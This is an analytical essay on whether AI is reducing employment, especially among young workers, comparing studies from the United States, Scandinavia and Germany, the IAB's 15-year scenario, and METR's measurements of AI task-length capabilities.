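log(expected number of workers) = a(firm, exposure group) + b(firm, month) + g(exposure group, month)

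The term a accounts for how many people a firm normally employs in each exposure group. The term b accounts for anything that changes staffing across the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. The remaining term, g, is the change in exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs at the same firm. In the invented example, g would be zero.

With this method, the authors still found a decline for the most exposed workers aged 22 to 25. Their note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reports a decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and about 16% by October. How well individual firms were doing therefore seemed to explain little of the result.

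That conclusion is less secure now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing and found that the within-firm estimates, which best exclude other causes, still point the same way but depend more on how the equation is specified. The headline figure has grown to 19%, but it is a raw comparison without the firm terms.

Even when it works well, the method can't remove a shock that hits one occupation at every firm, such as a general surplus of programmers. It can also remove part of AI's own effect, because b absorbs the losses of an advertising agency whose clients have switched to chatbots.

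### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive credit makes firms hire less, so critics suspect that rates explain the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on credit but has little AI exposure. They also split occupations by rate sensitivity and found that the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, as they acknowledge, because their data on rate sensitivity cover broad groups of occupations and don't distinguish young workers from old. The later data support their answer more strongly, since the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked.

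Over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic is another possible cause. But the authors find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They add that exposed young workers had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a correction. Over-hiring may well have contributed to the losses among software developers, but it doesn't explain the losses in other occupations.

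The most damaging objection is about timing, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes clear. Even a decline that began in early 2023 would be suspiciously early, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a product only a few months old. When the equation includes the firm terms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and the authors accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the spread of AI better, but it also means that nobody should attribute the whole raw gap since 2022 to AI.

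Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. A separate 2025 paper by Chandar alone, based on a US household survey, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

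Another American analysis, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), supports the pattern among the young. A version with data to the first half of 2026 reports that the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of change in exposure. (A standard deviation measures how widely occupations differ.) The fall was about 10% among those without a college degree. The losses were in clerical and customer-facing jobs, which is similar to the IAB's possible warning sign in non-graduate occupations.

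Total employment in the exposed occupations fell by 1.9%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall is not statistically significant. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% fall in their employment would by itself reduce the total by about 2%. Unemployment among young people in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer people entered them. But the estimate partly reflects the comparison group, which includes health care and other personal services, where employment remained strong.

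### Denmark: employers that use AI and those that don't

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied which Danish workers and employers had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

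The study compared the pay and hours of AI chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had also earned more before the release. After accounting for that earlier difference, the study found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

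AI did change users' work. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the software's output. Users also switched occupations more often, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings.

The result on beginners matters most for the German debate. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers fell in several exposed occupations, as in the United States. But the share of beginners on staff fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. They could rule out an extra fall of more than about a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, AI use there could have lowered the national share of beginners by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points.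 The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so most of it must have had other causes.

This is the best evidence against attributing a poor result for exposed occupations to AI, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size at issue in Germany. Beginners made up about 8% of staff, so a third of a point is about 4% of beginners. By the earlier dilution estimate, if establishments using AI lost 4% of their young workers, that would be enough to produce the IAB's entire gap of −1.2 points.

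The Danish comparison could also understate harm for two reasons. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group included many AI users. And a firm that stops hiring because it expects to use AI later would count as a non-user. Humlum and Vestergaard list such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible explanations for the national decline. Their data stop at the end of 2024, before the American gap reached its present size.

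### Sweden and Norway

The strongest European evidence of harm comes from Sweden. The study by Lodefalk and colleagues covers all employees in the country and uses much the same within-firm equation as the American study. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. The fall was 4.9% at ages 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose 1.3%.

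The authors also tested whether rising interest rates explained the decline. Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so the effects of the two should appear at different times. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by about a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this second fall was not statistically significant. However, more of the decline falls in the ChatGPT period when exposure is measured with the Eloundou ratings instead of the authors' own measure.

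Interest rates thus seem to have caused much of the fall in vacancies, but they don't readily explain why firms changed the age mix of their workers two years later. The loss among the young accelerated only in 2024 and 2025. A weakness of the study is that jobs more and less exposed to AI were already on different paths before ChatGPT. For young workers, though, the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction, so it is a less likely cause of the later fall. The study also has no data on which employers used AI.

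The result was different in Norway, a similar country. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employees up to February 2026, a later end date than in most European studies. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. Employment declined among young software developers, as it did in the United States, but there was no such decline among people aged 21 to 30 across the most exposed occupations as a whole.

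For this age group the estimated difference was +2.1%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to +7%, which excludes a loss as large as the American one but includes the German estimate of −1.2. For people in their thirties the Norwegian estimate is about +8%, in line with the IAB's gap of almost +6 points. Both Norwegian figures need caution, because the gaps between occupations had moved just as much before ChatGPT as after it. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by how much people use AI to automate tasks, the youngest workers in the most exposed group did begin to fall behind from mid-2025, but the difference was not statistically significant.

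The Swedish and Norwegian results may differ because they use different measures of exposure. The Swedish ranking puts authors, statisticians, mathematicians and economists at the top, while the largest occupations in Norway's most exposed group are policy administrators, office clerks and sales representatives. Some of the difference may also be chance. The age limits don't explain it, since the Swedish fall was nearly as large at ages 26 to 30 as at 22 to 25.

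*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study by Facius and Iacono that used Norwegian data going back to 2015. They found effects too small to be statistically significant, but saw a tendency for entry into exposed occupations to become harder, which is almost exactly what the IAB reported. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) reached a similar result. It repeated the American analysis for the whole Finnish population, found no systematic displacement, and attributes the changes in employment to demographic shifts.

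### 1.5 million missing American jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States is missing overall. It had about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than the total of about 33.4 million it would have reached if the pre-pandemic trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported the finding for the news site Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*.

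White-collar employment is about 1.5 million below where its earlier trend would have put it. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and on the earlier trend it would have risen by 800,000 by now. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

The calculation is simple subtraction:

shortfall = employment expected from the old trend − actual employment

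The calculation includes no measure of AI, so anything that slowed white-collar hiring after 2019 adds to the shortfall. Employment is about 4.5% below the path, which over roughly seven years means growth was only about 0.65 percentage points a year lower than before. The retirement of large age groups or slower immigration could account for part of that. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

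The size of the shortfall also depends on the years used to calculate the trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes the financial crisis and a long recovery, and a different starting year would give a different trend. The timing is also a problem, because the fall began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared and before the Stanford study's within-firm estimates show a significant decline.

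The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, which rules out a general slump but not causes specific to office work. The report's figures on job advertisements are somewhat better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. These figures at least compare industries by their use of AI, although technology firms, which use a lot of it, also over-hired during the pandemic.

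The subtitle of the Burning Glass Institute's report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, nevertheless presents AI as narrowing the first rung of office careers. That may be right, but the 1.5 million figure can't establish it.

### Why the German picture might be milder

Different measurements and a weak German economy could account for a good part of why the effect looks milder in Germany than in the United States. The IAB's age group is wider than the American one. If people aged 20 to 24 made up 30% of it and accounted for the whole gap, their gap would be −1.2 / 0.30, or −4 points, which is still much smaller than the American gap. But the two gaps start from different baselines, because young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew in the United States and shrank in Germany. In the most exposed German occupations, ifo found a 14% fall in employment at ages 20 to 24, larger than the American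 fall of 11%, though smaller birth cohorts explain some of the German fall.

#### Dismissal protection

German employers can't dismiss staff as easily as American ones, but American firms adjusted to AI by hiring less, and dismissal laws don't prevent German firms from doing the same. Strict protection for existing staff may even make the adjustment fall more heavily on beginners, as in a downturn.

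| Country | Dismissal protection | Young workers in exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Weak | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25 |
| Denmark | Weak | Fewer beginners in several occupations, mostly not because of employers' AI use |
| Sweden | Favours long service | 5.5% shortfall at ages 22–25 |
| Norway | Strong | No detectable gap at ages 21–30 |
| Germany | Strong | Gap of −1.2 points at ages 20–29, not significant |

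These five countries show no clear pattern, and they are too few to settle whether employment protection shields beginners. A larger comparison suggests it doesn't. Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Hernæs and Kostøl cite the same research as finding that AI exposure reduced advertisements more where employment protection was stricter. Lodefalk and colleagues likewise warn that Swedish law, which favours long-serving employees, could explain part of the age pattern they found.

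Dismissal protection may thus help explain why older Germans have kept their jobs, but it is a poor explanation for a mild result among young people.

#### Apprenticeships

An apprentice spends about three years learning a job in practice and often stays with the firm afterwards. In the American data, experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. A system that gives beginners this knowledge early might protect them too.

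That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it, and the limited indirect evidence points the other way. The IAB found its possible warning signal in non-graduate occupations, which people often enter through an apprenticeship. Denmark also trains many young people this way, and beginners there have lost ground in several exposed occupations. Finland relies much more on vocational schools and shows no loss. A proper test would compare apprentices with other beginners in the same occupation.

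#### Labour shortages

Large age groups are retiring in Germany, and firms that struggle to replace them have good reason to keep young staff even if AI takes over some of their tasks. But German shortages are most severe in nursing, construction and the skilled trades, which are mostly less exposed to AI. Strong demand there would raise employment in the less exposed group and make the employment gap more negative.

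Labour shortages could still protect young people overall by giving them other jobs to move into. The Finnish study mentions "structural and policy factors" as a likely reason for Finland's resilience, but that phrase is too broad to be evidence for any particular factor. In Germany, the employers who told ifo they were hiring no beginners most often said they needed no staff, which hardly suggests a shortage at the entry level.

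#### Slower adoption

The evidence is strongest for slower adoption, because surveys measure it. Low use of AI in German establishments limited how large any effect could have been by 2025.

The level of AI use explains differences between countries less well. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that Danish workers use AI about as much as American workers, but they found no losses at the workplaces that encouraged it. Norway ranks third in the world for AI use by the population, according to a Microsoft report that Hernæs and Kostøl cite, but shows no clear gap for the young. Norwegian firms have a smaller lead. The share of firms using AI rose from 11% in 2021 to 30% in 2025 in one survey, but in another it was 55% in 2025, so even the order of countries depends on the survey.

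Widespread use of AI by the public has evidently not been enough to produce a gap as large as the American one. If slow adoption is still the main reason for Germany's milder result, the German gap should widen most in establishments that use AI. The IAB could check this by linking its Establishment Panel to employment records by age, much as the Danish researchers did.

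## From "not yet" to the future: jobs lost, jobs created

The October study covers employment up to 2025, but most people who ask about AI and jobs want to know what happens next. The answer depends on net employment, the number of jobs AI creates minus the number it destroys.

### How employment can rise while AI replaces people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the usual framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines displace people from some tasks, two effects can offset the lost work. If production becomes cheaper, customers buy more or spend the savings on something else, and employers need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New technology also creates new tasks, many of which people do.

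Introducing AI also takes work. Fiedler (2026), in *KI verändert den Arbeitsmarkt*, summarises a paper on this by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Firms have to install AI systems, train their staff and reorganise their work, while other firms build data centres, power supplies and broadband networks.

In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 workers are spread evenly over ten tasks, and wages are the only cost. AI takes over two of the tasks at half the cost of the workers who did them, so prices fall by 10%, and customers buy 15% more.

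| | Change in jobs | Total jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | | 1,000 |
| AI takes over two tasks | −200 | 800 |
| Higher sales require more people for the other eight tasks | +120 | 920 |
| New tasks, such as checking the AI's output | +60 | 980 |
| Installing the AI and training staff | +50 | 1,030 |

Net employment rises by 30, although AI has displaced 200 people. But most of the installation work ends once the systems are running. If 40 of the 50 installation jobs disappear, the industry has 990 workers, ten fewer than before AI. A gain in the first years can therefore become a small loss even if the technology doesn't change.

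The result depends on demand and on the cost of AI. If customers bought only 5% more, higher sales would add 40 jobs instead of 120, and the total would be 950 even counting the installers. If AI cost 95% as much as the workers it replaced, prices would fall by just 1%. If customers were as responsive as before, sales would then rise by 1.5%, enough for 12 extra jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" because it is good enough to replace people but hardly makes anything cheaper. For a given number of lost tasks, AI that saves little money is worse for employment than AI that saves a lot.

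### The IAB's 15-year scenario

The framework gives no figures for Germany, but Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) estimated some in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a joint study by the IAB, BIBB and the economic research company GWS. They used the model behind QuBe, a long-running IAB and BIBB project that projects labour supply and demand by industry and occupation.

The researchers ran the model twice. The reference scenario continues past trends, including ordinary digitalisation and the ageing of the population. The AI scenario changes only the assumptions about AI, so any difference between the two results comes from those assumptions. They aimed to estimate possible orders of magnitude and did not present the AI scenario as a forecast.

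Of 63 industries, they expected AI use to increase in 43. They sorted these by how quickly AI would spread and set the largest effects it could have within 15 years:

| Spread of AI | Industries | Savings on materials and other inputs | Extra demand from new business models | Increase in labour productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very fast | 11 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Fast | 12 | 11.3% | 18.8% | 15% |
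| Moderate | 13 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Slow | 7 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 5% |

Not every effect applies to every industry. Farming and shipping, for example, get no extra demand. Zika and colleagues also assumed almost €200 billion of investment in German data centres for AI. They assumed that AI brings similar gains abroad, which makes imports cheaper and raises foreign demand for German exports.

In the first year, the AI scenario has about 100,000 jobs that don't exist in the reference scenario and lacks about 50,000 that do, a net gain of 50,000. Then efficiency gains start to outweigh the new work. Net employment is almost 100,000 below the reference scenario after five years and about 80,000 below it after ten. After 15 years, employment is about the same in both scenarios, with about 790,000 jobs lost and as many created. The economy grows 0.8 percentage points a year faster on average than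 in the reference scenario and ends up 11.3% larger, with almost the same number of workers.

#### What the 790,000 means

The 790,000 lost jobs are jobs that would exist in year 15 without the extra AI. The figure is not a count of people who will be dismissed, and some of these jobs don't exist yet. The 1.58 million jobs "in motion" in the headline of Fiedler's article are the sum of the losses and the gains.

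The true turnover would be higher than 790,000. The model divides the labour market into 41,472 combinations of industry, occupation and skill level, and gains and losses within a combination cancel out. If AI removes 500 jobs for skilled bookkeepers in retail and higher sales add 300, the count shows 200 lost.

In the reference scenario, employment still falls by 0.9 million between 2023 and 2040, mainly because the population is ageing. Over that period, 4.0 million jobs disappear and 3.1 million appear. AI leaves the decline roughly unchanged. The jobs it eliminates or creates total 1.6 million, a little over a fifth of the 7.1 million that the IAB expects to disappear or appear anyway.

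#### Industries and skill levels

IT and information services gain the most, with about 110,000 more workers than in the reference scenario after 15 years, thanks to data centres and new business models. Education gains because people need training. Hotels, restaurants and shops benefit because a richer population spends more.

Business support services lose the most workers, about 120,000. This industry includes call centres, typing services and credit agencies, whose customers could use AI to do the work themselves. Warehousing comes next, partly because firms that waste less material have fewer goods to store. Health care also has fewer workers than in the reference scenario, but Zika and colleagues don't regard this as bad news because the industry is short of staff.

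The job losses are among specialists and experts, the two highest of the four skill levels in the German classification of occupations. Specialists lose the most jobs in the medium term, and experts lose the most in the long term. According to Fiedler, by year 15 there are more unskilled and skilled workers than in the reference scenario. In an earlier IAB scenario about digitalisation without AI, less qualified workers lost jobs and highly qualified workers gained them.

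This does not necessarily conflict with the October study's possible warning signal in non-graduate occupations. That signal concerned workers in their twenties in the more exposed of those occupations. The scenario combines all ages, so it cannot show whether beginners bear more of the losses. It also sets no specific AI effects for individual occupations. Bank clerks and roofers can both count as skilled workers, and growth in roofing could hide job losses among bank clerks.

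#### What the balance depends on

New business models create the most jobs. Zika and colleagues write that without these models, or if German firms fell behind foreign competitors, the effect on employment would be clearly more negative throughout the 15 years. Fiedler's summary of the Bertelsmann paper instead attributes the balance to higher productivity, which makes German firms more competitive. In the IAB's calculation, higher productivity by itself reduces the number of workers needed, and extra sales have to make up for this.

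The employment result depends heavily on those sales. Employment doesn't change because output and output per worker both end up about 11% higher. As a rough calculation, if output per worker rose just as much but total output rose by only 8%, employment would be 1.08 / 1.113, or 97%, of its level in the reference scenario, a loss of about 1.3 million jobs. With weaker sales, productivity would probably rise less too, so the actual loss would be smaller. But the net change in employment is the difference between two large effects, so a modest error in either would produce a net gain or loss of jobs.

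The evidence for the extra demand is also weaker than for the productivity gains, because firms can already measure how much time AI saves on a task, but nobody can survey customers about products that don't exist. Zika and colleagues chose their assumptions partly because employment had often grown after earlier inventions. That is a reasonable starting point, but it means the scenario isn't independent evidence that AI will follow the same pattern.

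Finally, people have to be able to take the new jobs. A call-centre worker in Magdeburg can't simply take a job at a data centre near Frankfurt. Zika and colleagues say people would need to change jobs more often than in the reference scenario, and that the new jobs will appear only if employers find skilled workers to fill them.

### Firms respond late

Taking the October result as a sign that AI won't reduce future employment means assuming that firms had already responded to the AI available by 2025, that AI has not become much more capable since, and that whatever offset any job losses will continue to do so.

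The starting point is already out of date because the data end in 2025, at least nine months before the IAB published the study. The negative link among young workers was still growing when the data ended.

Firms also take time to change their staffing. Suppose an employer with 100 clerks buys AI software in early 2025 and decides it needs only 84. It dismisses nobody, but eight clerks leave each year and it doesn't replace them. At the end of 2025 it still has 92 clerks, so the data show only half of the planned cut. Only about a quarter of German establishments used generative AI that year, so many employers had not yet bought the software.

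The IAB's scenario starts with a gain, turns into a loss and then recovers, so good employment figures in the early years are to be expected even if losses follow. However, a shortfall of 100,000 is only about 0.2% of German employment, and an ordinary change in the economy could easily hide it.

Job creation is also delayed, because new products and firms take years to develop. Zika and colleagues write that upheavals on the scale they assume will only begin to show in ten years. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which 830,000 jobs, more than half the final total, have already appeared or disappeared after five years.

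### AI has improved since 2025

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the AI takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

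| Date | Longest 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | about 5 hours |
| March 2026 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The two figures from early 2026 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the latest from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Over these 20 months the horizon grew about 32-fold, which is five doublings, or one every four months on average. Most of the doublings came before the end of 2025, but the horizon has grown more than fivefold since then, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

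These figures are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate, because METR had few tasks that long. The November figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because it uses a new set of harder tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Growth between two and 30 minutes would therefore exaggerate progress. But the increase since March 2025 is entirely above 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

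The length of the tasks AI can complete matters for job displacement. When AI could do 50 minutes of work at a time, somebody still had to divide a project into small pieces, check each one and put them together. A model that can complete 27 hours of work, more than three working days, can take over an assignment that a firm might once have given to a junior developer.

#### Benchmarks and real work

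A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, such as running a payroll. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much office work. METR has now added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

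In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

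A factor of 33 is large, but it is only about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's extrapolated level in about a year and a half. It would take longer if, as Naam argues, real work is progressing more slowly and the gap is widening. His figures are a reason to expect effects on jobs later than METR's chart suggests, but they are only weak evidence that there will be no effects.

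In the IAB's scenario, Zika and colleagues limited the productivity gain to 20% over 15 years, even in the industries that adopt AI fastest, based on sources from 2024 and 2025. The progress since 2025 makes that limit look low for software and some other office work. A higher limit would mean more jobs displaced, and the extra demand would also have to grow to keep employment steady.

### Costs and habits slow adoption

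Firms that use AI for more than the occasional letter have to pay to collect and clean their data, connect the software to their systems and make sure that they comply with the law. Zika and colleagues also assume that training costs €1,347 per person and course, and that the participation rate rises to 80%. With 80% taking part, one course would cost a firm with 100 employees almost €108,000. Firms that use free chatbots avoid most of these costs, but such chatbots are also less likely to replace a whole job.

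Earlier predictions are also a reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that machines could take over 47% of American jobs within one or two decades. Thirteen years later, nothing close to that has happened. A 2020 IAB analysis, which Zika and colleagues cite, found that even German occupations with many tasks computers could do had not shrunk. They had tended to grow more slowly than others, but some had grown strongly.

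Those predictions were wrong mostly about how employers would use what machines can do, and that is still uncertain. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because AI can do more than routine work and office workers can start using it without new machinery. I expect adoption to be slower than the growth in AI's abilities but faster than it was for industrial robots.

### A shrinking workforce

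Germany's workforce is shrinking regardless of AI. The IAB expects employment to fall by 0.9 million by 2040, about nine times the largest net shortfall in its AI scenario.

The wave of retirements makes job losses easier to absorb. An employer that needs fewer people can wait for some to retire, and someone who loses a job has less competition for the next one. Zika and colleagues think AI could help a smaller workforce maintain the country's prosperity. But beginners benefit less from the retirements, because a firm that doesn't replace a retiring clerk has one fewer opening for a young one. Retirements also don't create vacancies where displaced workers need them; for example, a hospital that needs nurses can't easily use a copywriter who has lost their job.

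An ageing population will also make future employment figures harder to interpret. As in the spring of 2026, employment may fall while unemployment hardly rises. That pattern suggests that people are retiring, especially if many vacancies stay open. If AI were displacing people faster than other employers could hire them, unemployment would rise and vacancies would fall. A recession would have much the same effect, so researchers would still have to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI.

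Arntz's call in the IAB press release to keep observing AI beyond 2025 is therefore sensible, and the scenario suggests sectors to watch as well as the youngest workers. If the scenario is roughly right, employment should fall below its earlier trend in call centres and secretarial services and rise above it in IT services. If jobs are lost without the expected new business, the IAB's long-run balance of zero will be too optimistic.
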